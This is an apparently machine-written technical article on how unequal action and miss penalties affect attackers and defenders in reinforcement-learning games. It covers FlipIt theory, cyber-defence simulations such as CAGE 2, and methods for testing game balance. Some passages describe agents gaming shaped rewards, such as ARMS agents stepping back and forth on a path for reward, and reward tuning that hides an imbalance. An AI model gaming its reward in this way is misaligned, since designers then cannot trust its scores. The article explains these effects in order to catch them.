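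In FlipIt, a player that moves while it already holds the resource gains only the knowledge that it still had control. Van Dijk and colleagues call such a move wasted. A useful move costs the same amount, so FlipIt has an action cost rather than a penalty for wasted actions.

### What happens when one side's moves cost more?

Suppose both players move at regular intervals, each starting at a random time. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that, if neither player learns anything during the game, regular intervals are better than intervals drawn at random from a fixed distribution with the same average rate of play.

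The defender moves α₀ times per second at a cost of k₀ per move, and the attacker moves α₁ times per second at a cost of k₁. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the attacker moves at most once between two defender moves, and it does so with probability α₁/α₀. It then holds the resource for half the interval on average. The benefits are therefore:

Defender: 1 − α₁/(2α₀) − k₀α₀

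Attacker: α₁/(2α₀) − k₁α₁

The attacker's benefit equals α₁ × (1/(2α₀) − k₁). The attacker should move more often if the term in brackets is positive and stop moving if it is negative. The attacker will settle at a nonzero rate below the defender's only if the term is zero, which requires α₀ = 1/(2k₁).

At the defender's best rate, moving slightly more often brings no further gain, so the derivative of its benefit is zero, which gives α₁/(2α₀²) = k₀. Substituting the defender's rate, α₀ = 1/(2k₁), gives α₁ = k₀/(2k₁²), and the defender holds the resource for a fraction 1 − k₀/(2k₁) of the time.

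This applies when k₀ is at most k₁, and it matches the first theorem in van Dijk and colleagues. If the defender's moves cost more, the two players swap places in the formulas. Jiao, Chen and Hong (2025), in *BG-FlipIn*, add an insider who may steal or leak part of the resource. When the insider does nothing and the defender's moves cost more, their model gives the same rates as the original theorem.

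| Defender's cost | Attacker's cost | Defender's moves per second | Attacker's moves per second | Defender's possession | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 67% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 83% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 67% | 0.33 | 0 |

Doubling the attacker's cost from 1.5 to 3 makes both players move less often, but the attacker cuts back more. The defender gains possession while spending half as much on moves.

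The attacker's benefit is zero in every row because it spends exactly as much on moves as it gains from possession. Its share of possession falls from 50% to 17% over the first three rows, but a designer who looked only at average rewards would miss this change.

When the defender's cost doubles in the last two rows, the defender moves as often as before, but the attacker moves twice as often. Similarly, a penalty on the guard in the firing game changed the attacker's behaviour. In FlipIt, however, raising the attacker's cost also slows the attacker.

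Possession depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so halving the defender's cost gives it the same share as doubling the attacker's. With costs of 0.5 for the defender and 1.5 for the attacker, the defender again holds the resource 83% of the time, but both players move twice as often as they do with costs of 1 and 3.

The share of moves a player wastes is a poor measure of how well it plays in these equilibria. The attacker never wastes a move, because the defender always moves at least once between two attacker moves. The defender wastes a third of its moves when the attacker's cost is 1.5 and two thirds when it is 3. It wastes a larger share because it already holds the resource most of the time.

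### Driving the attacker out

The defender can do better still if it commits to moving at a rate slightly above 1/(2k₁). The attacker then loses on average with every move, so it does best to stop. If a move costs the defender 1 and the attacker 3, the defender holds the resource all the time and spends about 0.17 per second. Its benefit is about 0.83 instead of 0.67.

This isn't an equilibrium, because once the attacker has stopped, the defender could save money by slowing down. It works only if the defender sticks to its rate, much as a guard in the firing game could gain by committing to a firing rate first.

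Regular moves are also easy to exploit if the attacker learns when the defender last moved. The attacker can then move immediately after the defender and hold the resource for almost the whole interval. To make this unprofitable, the defender has to move more than once every k₁ seconds, twice the rate needed against an attacker without this information. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can instead make the information useless by moving at random times, with the same chance of moving at every moment.

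### What do learning agents do in FlipIt?

Most experiments with learning agents in FlipIt use one learner and an opponent with a fixed strategy. *QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) used Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each state. When the agent moves, it finds out when its opponent last moved.

The agent's training reward penalises wasted moves. In the main test, the move cost was 25 and the opponent moved every 50 steps. Waiting earned nothing, a wasted move lost 25, and a successful takeover earned (50 − 25) ÷ 5 = 5 by the paper's formula. If the agent couldn't tell good moments from bad ones, 83% of its moves would have to succeed for it to break even.

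The agent still learned to play almost perfectly, because it could use the time since the opponent's last move. At any given time after that move, the agent's own move is either always wasted or always successful, so it can learn to avoid the bad times without giving up the good ones. It nearly reached the best possible benefit of 0.48, which comes from holding the resource for 49 of every 50 steps and subtracting 25 for one move. Learning took as few as 8,000 steps with no random exploration, but about 64,000 with a lot of it, because random moves were often wasted.

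Oakley and Oprea also compared the agent with a "greedy" strategy that is given the opponent's timing in advance but optimises only up to its own next move. For move costs below 45, the agent's average benefit was 5–50% higher. The greedy strategy sometimes stopped playing after its first move, even though continuing would have increased its benefit.

The agent learned more slowly when moves had higher costs. Against an opponent that moved at random times, on average every 100 steps, it learned to play well within 16,000 steps when moves were low-cost. Oakley and Oprea ran the highest-cost settings for up to about 4 million steps. The best interval between moves is 53 steps at a cost of 10 but 389 at a cost of 90, so an agent with high-cost moves gets much less practice at moving at the best interval.

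Greige and Chin (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in FlipIt*, replaced the table of estimates with a neural network. Both players gained 1 point for each step they held the resource and lost 4 for each move. Against opponents that moved every 10 to 100 steps, the defender learned to move at the same time as its opponent, and it kept control of the resource because ties went to the defender.

When the opponent moved every three or four steps, the defender learned never to move. This was the right choice, because even a perfectly timed move would have lost it 4 points and gained at most 4 from possession. The agents that stopped firing in Space Fortress looked equally passive, but they had failed to learn an available, profitable strategy. To tell the two cases apart, a designer needs to know what a skilled player could earn by acting.

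### Paying to look before acting

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) added an action that lets a player check who has the resource without taking it. In most of the paper's experiments, a game lasted 100 steps, and each step of possession earned 1. A check cost 1 and a takeover move cost 2 for both players.

With these costs, a player can keep control and still score badly. In one matchup between two scripted players that speed up when challenged, the defender averaged −100 points. It would get the same score by moving every turn and never losing the resource, since it would gain 100 points for possession and lose 200 for moves.

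Cadet and colleagues trained a single defender against five types of scripted attacker. They compared several ways of choosing which attacker it should practise against:

| Defender | Average reward | Time in possession |
|---|---|---|
| Best scripted defender | 13.8 | Not given |
| Learned against one attacker type after another | 23.2 | Not given |
| Learned against all types equally | 25.8 | 61% |
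| Practice chosen using a target of 50% possession | 31.1 | 76% |
| Practice chosen using a target of 70% possession | 27.4 | 81% |

The defender with the most possession had the higher target, which raised its possession by 5 percentage points but lowered its reward by nearly 4 points. Whether it is a better defender depends on whether the action costs represent something the designer cares about, such as interruptions to users, or exist only to guide training.

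The best strategy depended on the cost of checking. When a check cost half as much as a takeover move, scripted defenders generally did better by moving on a schedule or at random than by checking first. When a check cost only a twentieth as much, the best scripted defender checked on every step and took the resource back as soon as it had lost it. This let it avoid wasted moves even though they carried no extra penalty.

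In a further experiment, the agent also practised against its own earlier versions, with the low penalty for checking. It learned to check often and retake the resource when necessary. When two versions of the agent played each other, they reached a stalemate in which each retook the resource from the other.

None of these three studies trains two learners with different costs. Oakley and Oprea varied the learner's cost and kept the opponent's at 1, but the opponent followed a fixed schedule, so it couldn't respond. Cadet and colleagues leave unequal costs to future work. The exact result for FlipIt therefore comes from theory, and these experiments don't show whether two learning agents would reach it.

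### Penalties for repairs in simulated networks

A defender in a simulated computer network wastes an action when it repairs a healthy machine or blocks a legitimate user. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, studied penalty sizes in CAGE 2, a simulation built for a competition between automated defenders.

The CAGE 2 defender loses between 0.1 and 1 point for a machine under the attacker's full control, depending on the machine's importance, and 10 points when the attacker disrupts the most critical server. It also loses 1 point when it restores a machine to its original state, because restoring interrupts the people using that machine. This penalty is an action cost because it applies whether or not the machine needed repair.

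Bates and colleagues trained defenders with four versions of these penalties, 15 times each, and scored them all by the original rules. One scripted attacker knew the network and headed almost straight for the critical server. The other explored each part of the network before moving on. These are the average scores over 100 steps, where closer to zero is better:

| Penalties in training | Against the direct attacker | Against the exploring attacker |
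|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.1, 1 and 10 | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| Uneven: 0.1, 10 and 100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

None of the changes significantly affected the final score against the direct attacker, but two of them made the defender's losses about two and a half times as large against the exploring attacker. A designer who tested the four versions only against the direct attacker would have missed these larger losses.

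The uneven penalties may have made some repairs not worth making. The defender loses 0.1 per step while the attacker controls a minor machine. Under the original rules, a repair with a penalty of 1 is worthwhile if it keeps the attacker out for more than 10 steps. In the uneven version, penalties of 1 became 10, so the same repair would have to keep the attacker out for more than 100 steps, which is longer than the whole test. Avoiding the 0.1 loss would then not justify the repair, though the defender might still make it to stop the attacker from going further.

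This can't explain why dividing every penalty by 10 did just as much harm, since that leaves the balance between a repair and a lost machine unchanged. Bates and colleagues suggest that small, rare penalties gave the agent too weak a signal to learn efficiently. A change of scale can therefore affect how well a program with fixed settings learns, even when the best policy stays the same.

Both weak defenders may have neglected minor machines. Judging by the scores for 50 and 100 steps, they lost about 0.5 points per step in the later part of an episode, compared with 0.16 for the original defender. Leaving three or four more minor machines to the attacker would produce a difference of about this size, but the paper doesn't report which machines the attacker held.

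In another experiment, Bates and colleagues added a reward for every quiet step, meaning one that would otherwise have scored 0. With a bonus of 1, a needless repair scored 2 points less than a quiet step, instead of 1. But a step with one minor machine lost now scored 1.1 points less than a quiet step, instead of 0.1, so the penalty for repairs shrank relative to the penalty for the losses they prevented. The defender's scores against the two attackers, −15.8 and −17.2, stayed close to the original ones.

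### Do defenders need a penalty for each action?

Another option is to reward the defender only for the state of the network. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) tested this in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulation, with 2 to 50 machines in a line. One defender got 1 point for each step that ended with no machine compromised. A second lost 1 point per compromised machine. A third lost 1 point only when every machine was compromised, and usually did worst.

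The result depended on who moved first within each step. These are the average numbers of compromised machines, counted after every action, for defenders that could only scan the network or repair a machine:

| Machines | Attacker first, reward for a clean network | Attacker first, penalty per machine | Defender first, reward for a clean network | Defender first, penalty per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
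| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.57 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 7.68 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

The attacker tried to spread on 90% of steps and always succeeded, so 0.90 was the best possible score. When the attacker moved first, the reward for a clean network produced perfect defenders at every network size. The defender could repair the damage before the step ended, so it often received the reward and could learn which actions earned it.

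When the defender moved first, the step ended with a clean network only if the attacker did nothing. The clean-network reward therefore became too rare, and the penalty per machine worked better in the larger networks. Giving the defender decoys, which could stop an attack in advance, made the clean-network reward the best choice again.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, extended the comparison to five reward schemes and to CAGE 2. Comparing two of the schemes in Yawning Titan comes close to a direct test of action penalties. Both took away 1 point per compromised machine, and one also penalised the defender's actions. Averaged over all network sizes and turn orders, defenders did worse with the action penalties than without them. The schemes that rewarded a clean network did better than both.

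Bates and colleagues also found that defenders could learn to use disruptive actions sparingly even when they were not penalised for them. One likely reason is that a defender gets only one action per step. Repairing a healthy machine uses up a step in which it could have done something useful, just as a guard who wastes a bullet has one fewer to fire later. However, the defender may still disturb users whenever that helps keep the network clean, because it is no longer penalised for doing so.

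The attackers in these experiments follow scripts, so the results don't show how an opponent would adapt to a defender that has become less likely to act.

### When the attacker learns too

Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, trained both sides in a simulated service with background traffic from ordinary users. A successful attack earned the attacker 100 and a successful defence earned the defender 100. Most of the attacker's actions cost 0.125 or 0.25. The defender's cost much more:

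| Defender's action or mistake | Cost |
|---|---|
| Set a trap | 4 |
| Limit traffic from one address | 8 |
| Limit traffic to one part of the service | 12 |
| Shut down one part of the service | 40 |
| Block a normal request | 8 |

The last row shows a wasted-action penalty, and the others show action costs. If a successful attack also takes 100 points from the defender, shutting down part of the service must raise the chance of a successful defence by at least 20 percentage points (40 ÷ 200) to be worthwhile.

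In FlipIt, the player with lower action costs has the advantage. In Shahid and colleagues' game, the attacker's usual actions had far lower costs than the defender's, yet the defender kept the attacker's win rate close to zero under the standard settings. It relied mainly on traffic limits and a few traps, and it blocked few normal requests. The researchers attribute much of its success to its ability to see past traffic. A single attack also needed many actions, so the cost of one action is a poor guide to the total cost of winning.

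In the study, learning was faster and less variable with reward shaping than without it, but shaping could also change the agents' behaviour. The paper gives no figures for this comparison and doesn't vary the two sides' costs separately. It calls the game zero-sum, although the attacker's reward table has no gain to match the 40 points the defender loses by shutting down part of the service.

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) trained attackers in an extended version of CAGE 2. Under the standard rewards, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, except for the defender's penalty for restoring a machine. The game is therefore general-sum, and the attacker gains nothing directly by provoking the defender into restoring machines unnecessarily.

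Attackers that got extra rewards for progress succeeded more often than those trained with the standard rewards. Defenders that then trained against these attackers learned to reduce their success. The study didn't vary the cost of repairs, so it can't show how that cost affects the contest.

### Would FlipIt's result hold in a shooting game?

In FlipIt, raising the attacker's cost helps the defender, which supports the direction of Deka and Sycara's observation. But FlipIt doesn't reproduce their claim that attackers always won under other penalties, because with equal costs each player holds the resource half the time.

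The result also depends on FlipIt penalising every move, while FortAttack penalises only misses. Suppose FlipIt penalised only wasted moves. As long as the defender moved more often, the attacker would never waste a move, so it could speed up without penalty until it matched the defender. The same is true with the roles reversed. If both players move at regular intervals, then in every equilibrium they move equally often and each holds the resource half the time. Neither is penalised, because each always finds that the other has taken the resource.

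If only wasted moves were penalised, by 1 for the defender and 3 for the attacker, the defender would have possession 50% of the time, compared with 83% when the same penalties apply to every move. Penalising wasted moves stops either player from moving faster than the other, but making the penalties unequal gives neither side an advantage.

In a shooting game, even a well-timed shot can miss, so unequal penalties for misses can still affect the two sides differently. The effect should shrink as the players' aim improves.

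Agents in FortAttack can also see their opponents before they fire, while a FlipIt player has to move, or spend points on a check, to find out whether a move was needed. Some of the waste in FlipIt is therefore needed to get information. In FortAttack, a miss is more likely to come from poor aim or firing when no one is in range, and an agent can learn to avoid both.

An attacker in FlipIt has only one way to compete, so it stops playing if the cost is high enough. In FortAttack, however, an attacker that stops shooting can still run for the fort.

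## How can a designer test whether unequal penalties balance a game?

Unlike FlipIt, FortAttack has no exact solution. To find out whether unequal penalties balance a game like FortAttack, a designer has to train agents under different penalties and compare the results. Which results to compare depends on what the penalties are meant to achieve.

### Equal wins, useful opponents or realism

A designer might want both sides to win equally often, each side to be a useful training opponent for the other, or the agents to behave like real attackers and guards. Deka and Sycara cited both win rates and realism when they penalised attackers more.

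A penalty can achieve one aim and fail at another. Suppose the attackers' penalty is so large that they never shoot, but still sneak past the guards in half the games. The win rates are equal and the attackers may look realistic, but they are poor training opponents because the guards never learn to protect themselves from shots.

Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, found a similar gap between good results and useful training. In Hill's game, four defenders slide along one edge of a grid and shoot at units that an attacker sends toward them. The game ends when a unit gets through or a defender dies. Defenders trained against a random attacker survived for 216 steps on average, compared with 83 for those trained against a learning attacker. Each group faced the kind of attacker it had trained with, so the longer survival may only mean that the random attacker was easier. The defenders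 trained against the random attacker also learned few tactics. They spread out to cover several lanes less than once per 1,000 steps, compared with about 43 times for those trained against the learning attacker.

Very uneven win rates can also make both sides worse training opponents. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a cat against four mice in the commercial chase game *Tom & Jerry*, in *Mastering Asymmetrical Multiplayer Game with Multi-Agent Asymmetric-Evolution Reinforcement Learning*. They report that learning stalled when one side won too often. The losing side had few successes to learn from, and most of its experiments led to more losses. The winning side rarely faced a difficult position and lost the ability to handle one. The win rates didn't have to be equal, though. The final cat won just over 40% of games against the final mice, which beat human players in 64 of 65 games.

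### Sixteen penalty settings

Agents can learn from any mixture of rewards, but the designer should score them all by the game's native reward. The Space Fortress experiments scored every agent with the game's original points. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* nearly does the same for FortAttack, but it also penalises the learning guard for getting shot, so the guard's average score mixes its own survival with the team's result.

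Next, the designer should vary each side's penalty separately. Four levels per side, such as 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 point per miss, give 16 combinations, four of them with equal penalties. If the attackers won every game when both sides lost 0.1 per miss, but not when both lost 1, the problem wouldn't simply be that the penalties were equal. Testing all 16 combinations would also let the designer separate the effect of lowering the attackers' penalty from that of raising the guards', which Deka and Sycara's remark doesn't do.

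The designer should keep everything else the same, including the other rewards and the amount of training. The designer should also choose the amount of training in advance, because the lead can change several times in one run and they could easily stop when the result looks the way they hoped.

For every test game, the designer should record who won, whether time ran out, and each side's shots, hit rate and distance travelled. Defining tactics in advance also helps, because a program can then count them. Hill, for example, counted defenders as focusing their fire when at least three of the four shared a lane for two steps. These counts should be divided by the number of steps in the game, because a longer game gives more opportunities for any tactic.

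### How many runs and games?

Training each of the 16 combinations in the grid with five random seeds takes 80 runs. FortAttack took one to two days to train on a laptop, so ten laptops could finish in about 8 to 16 days.

Suppose the final teams from each run then play 1,000 games. At a true win rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually be within about 3 points of the true one. With only 100 games, it could be 10 points off.

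This covers only the luck of individual games. Runs with the same penalties can also end in different strategies. If their true win rates typically differ from the average by 10 points (the standard deviation), the uncertainty for one combination is much larger:

| Seeds | Games per run | Standard error of the average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 4.5 points |
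| 20 | 1,000 | 2.3 points |

Using four times as many seeds halves the error, but playing ten times as many games from the same seeds barely reduces it. A designer who treated the 5,000 games from five seeds as independent would calculate an error of 0.7 points, which is far too small.

Five seeds would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one Deka and Sycara describe, where attackers win nearly every game under one setting and about half under another. To detect smaller effects, the designer can average over the guards' penalty, which gives 20 runs for each level of the attackers' penalty. But the average could hide an interaction, for example if the attackers' penalty matters only when the guards' penalty is small.

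The combination closest to 50% will probably be partly lucky, because the designer picked it from 16 combinations. In *RuleSmith* (2026), language models play a small strategy game while a program searches for fair rules, testing each set in 16 to 64 games. One search ended with rules that looked perfectly balanced, but in 300 new games one side won 57.7%. A side with that win rate has about a 16% chance of splitting 16 games evenly, compared with 20% in a balanced game. The designer should therefore retest the chosen penalties with new seeds as well as new games.

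### Playing saved policies against each other

Two teams that trained together may be balanced only because they have adapted to each other. To check this, the designer can save policies throughout training and play every saved attacker against every saved guard, including those from other runs. The attackers' win rates might look like this:

| Saved attackers | Against untrained guards | Against guards in front of the fort | Against guards spread out | Average |
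|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush the fort | 100% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Attack from the side | 100% | 80% | 40% | 73% |

Among these saved policies, the game is balanced. If the guards stay in front of the fort 25% of the time and spread out 75% of the time, neither attack wins more than 50% of games. The attackers can guarantee themselves a 50% win rate by using each attack half the time. Their overall average of 67% wrongly suggests that they have the advantage, because it includes games against untrained guards, which no sensible defence would use.

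This calculation treats choosing a saved policy as a game and finds that game's Nash equilibrium. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* used the same idea, called Nash averaging, to choose opponents for testing its football agents. Adding copies of a policy doesn't change the result of Nash averaging, but it can change a plain average or an Elo rating.

The football study also shows that a single rating can mislead. Team B won or drew 71.1% of its games against C, C 65.3% against A, and A 59.7% against B. Yet Elo ratings ranked B first and A fifth of ten teams, and predicted that B would beat A 62% of the time.

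Matching attackers from one training run against guards from another can also show which side a penalty has changed. Suppose raising the attackers' penalty lowers their win rate from 80% to 50%. The designer can play the new attackers against guards trained when the penalty was smaller. If the attackers still win only 50% of games, the higher penalty has made them weaker. If they win 80%, the guards in the new runs must have improved.

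Saved policies can still share a weakness that none of them exploits. A stricter test is to freeze one side and train a new opponent against it. Chen and colleagues judged their agents by how much such an opponent could gain.

Human testers can also look for weaknesses. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), two professional game testers played capture the flag against agents trained at DeepMind. After six hours on one fixed map, the testers had learned the routes the agents usually took and could beat them consistently. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. Agents that look strong in varied games can therefore have weaknesses that opponents find only by studying the agents in one setting.

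### Reading the results

The same win rate can come from very different play. In this invented example, a larger miss penalty balances the game in two different ways:

| Attackers | Games won | Games that run out of time | Shots per attacker | Hit rate | Distance travelled per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty | 80% | 5% | 20 | 4% | 1.6 |
| Large penalty, careful attackers | 50% | 5% | 3 | 20% | 1.6 |
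| Large penalty, passive attackers | 50% | 45% | 0.5 | 4% | 0.9 |

The careful attackers still advance but take fewer, better shots. The passive attackers win less because they stay back, hardly shoot and let time run out, much as agents did in MiniHedgemony after its designers added penalties. A designer who looked only at wins would consider the two settings equally good.

If attackers win as often as before but earn a lower average reward, they may just be losing more points for the same misses. The designer can check this by recalculating the rewards from the recorded games with the same penalties for everyone.

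Balance can also disappear when the players change. *RuleSmith* tuned its game for different pairs of players, using a small and a large version of the same language model. One side, the Empire, has soldiers and farmers, and the other, the Nomads, has cavalry. These are the Empire's wins out of 100 games under two of the tuned sets of rules:

| Rules tuned for | Players the rules were tuned for | Small model on both sides | Small Empire, large Nomads |
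|---|---|---|---|
| Large model on both sides | 51 | 53 | 24 |
| Large Empire, small Nomads | 52 | 37 | 6 |

The first set of rules keeps the game close to even when both players are equally good. The second compensates for a weak Nomad player, so the Empire does badly when the Nomads are stronger. Unequal penalties could have the same problem if they only compensate for guards that learn slowly. The designer could test for this by equalising the penalties late in training. If the game stays balanced, the unequal penalties were needed only while the guards caught up.

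### Other ways to balance a game

Designers can change the rules instead of the rewards. *RuleSmith* adjusts 12 numbers, including the health, damage and price of units. The Empire won every game under the initial rules, but 47.6% of 500 new games under one set of tuned rules. *Level the Level* (2025) balances players with different abilities by changing only the map, for example by moving resources closer to one player's starting point. Designers can also aim for win rates other than 50%. With the method in *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* (2020), they specify how often each strategy should beat each of the others, and a program adjusts the rules to match.

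A penalty used in training affects only the agents that learn from it, so it wouldn't make people playing FortAttack shoot less. A change to the rules would affect everyone who plays, but it would also change the game, which is a drawback if the designer wants to study the original.

Limiting ammunition is a rule change that directly targets wasted shots. Hill's defenders instead each have an energy supply of up to 1,000 units, which regains 1 unit per step. A shot uses 10 units and a move uses 5. Once the supply is empty, a defender can shoot at most once every ten steps, and every move delays its next shot. A designer could give attackers a smaller supply than guards, although Hill didn't test different sizes.

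Another option is to give the weaker side more training. In *Tom & Jerry*, Sun and colleagues divided the computers that generated practice games between the cat and the mice. The mice were harder to train and always got 50–80% of the computers. When the cat was ahead, the mice's share rose by a quarter of the gap in win rates. For example, if the cat won 70% of games and the mice 30%, the mice's share would rise by 10 percentage points, from 60% to 70%. After a week, mice trained this way were stronger than those trained with a fixed division, and an equal division was worst.

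Sun and colleagues also gave the weaker side temporary advantages, such as more experienced characters, and sometimes started the stronger side in a difficult position. They removed these aids once the win rates evened out, so the agents still learned the original game. The designers also chose the two sides' rewards partly to balance win rates, but they didn't test how much the rewards contributed to that balance.

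Training against past opponents mainly keeps agents from forgetting how to beat old strategies. In *Tom & Jerry*, using old opponents in 20% of games produced stronger mice than using none or using them in 50%. Chen and colleagues found that relying more on past opponents didn't always help. In one football exercise, ordinary self-play had an exploitability of 0.48, where lower is better, while two methods that trained against pools of past policies scored 0.83 and 0.80. In another exercise, self-play scored 0.83 and the pool methods 0.63 and 0.85. Each score is an average of three runs, and some varied a lot between runs.

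### Tuning the rewards automatically

A designer can let a program adjust the penalties during training instead of testing a grid of them. In DeepMind's capture-the-flag game, Jaderberg and colleagues gave agents a reward or penalty for each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag or getting tagged by an opponent. Each of the 30 agents had its own sizes for these rewards and penalties. Reinforcement learning improved each agent's policy using its own rewards, while an evolutionary program compared the agents by their chances of winning. The program replaced the policies and reward sizes of weaker agents with those of stronger ones, then randomly raised or lowered some of the copied sizes by 20%.

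The reward for picking up the flag started high and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. The clearest measure of the benefit of evolving the rewards is a test without opponents, where pairs of agents only had to fetch flags. Agents with evolved rewards scored 23 flags per match, and otherwise similar agents using the game's standard points scored 14. The gain is large, but the test measures navigation and teamwork rather than fighting.

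DeepMind's 2019 football agents evolved in a similar way. The program used match results to choose which of 32 agents to copy, and it adjusted the rewards for scoring, running toward the ball and moving the ball toward the goal, along with the penalty for conceding. The reward for running toward the ball soon mattered less. The penalty for conceding fell almost to zero and rose again late in training, as the agents learned to attack first and defend later. The step-by-step comparison of methods includes no agents whose rewards and penalty stayed fixed, so it doesn't show how much the tuning helped.

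A newer method creates the frequent rewards from scratch. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) trained a neural network on pairs of short stretches of play to give more of the new reward to whichever stretch had earned more of the original, rare one. They proved that the Nash equilibria stay the same if both rewards rank all possible courses of play in the same order.

The proof assumes that chance plays no part, which is rarely true in a shooting game. Suppose a guard gets 0 for a loss, 1 for a draw and 10 for a win. An even chance of winning or losing gives 5 on average, which is better than a certain draw. Raising the reward for a draw to 9 leaves the ranking of the three outcomes unchanged, but the guard now does better to settle for the draw.

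Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on agents that navigate a grid to a series of destinations, without opponents. Each agent earned a small reward for every step along its planned path but received it only every 20 steps. With 16 agents and ten training runs, the average total was 2,156 with ARMS, 1,307 with potential-based shaping and 1,213 with no shaping.

But under these settings, the 16 ARMS agents together reached only about one destination every two episodes, because they stepped back and forth on the path and earned reward half the time. More random exploration during training raised this to about eight per episode. The original reward was only a stand-in for reaching destinations, so even the unshaped score was misleading.

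Scoring the tuning program on shaped rewards is even riskier, because the program can improve its score by changing the rewards. Suppose attackers win 80% of games, with 10 points for a win and −10 for a loss, so attackers average 6 and guards −6. A program built to equalise these averages could penalise attackers 1 point per miss. If attackers keep missing 12 shots per game, both sides then average −6, and the game looks balanced although attackers still win 80% of games. A program built to maximise the attackers' reward would remove the penalty, even if attackers played better with it.

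Scoring the program on wins avoids this problem, but DeepMind's programs looked for rewards that helped agents win. Such a program would keep a large penalty for attackers only if it helped them win. Balancing a game requires a different score, such as the one in *RuleSmith*, which adds half the draw rate to the two sides' distances from a 50% win rate. If each side wins 10% of games and the rest are draws, the score is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2, while an even split without draws scores 0. A program could still reach 0 by making the stronger side play badly, so the designer should also train new opponents against the tuned agents.
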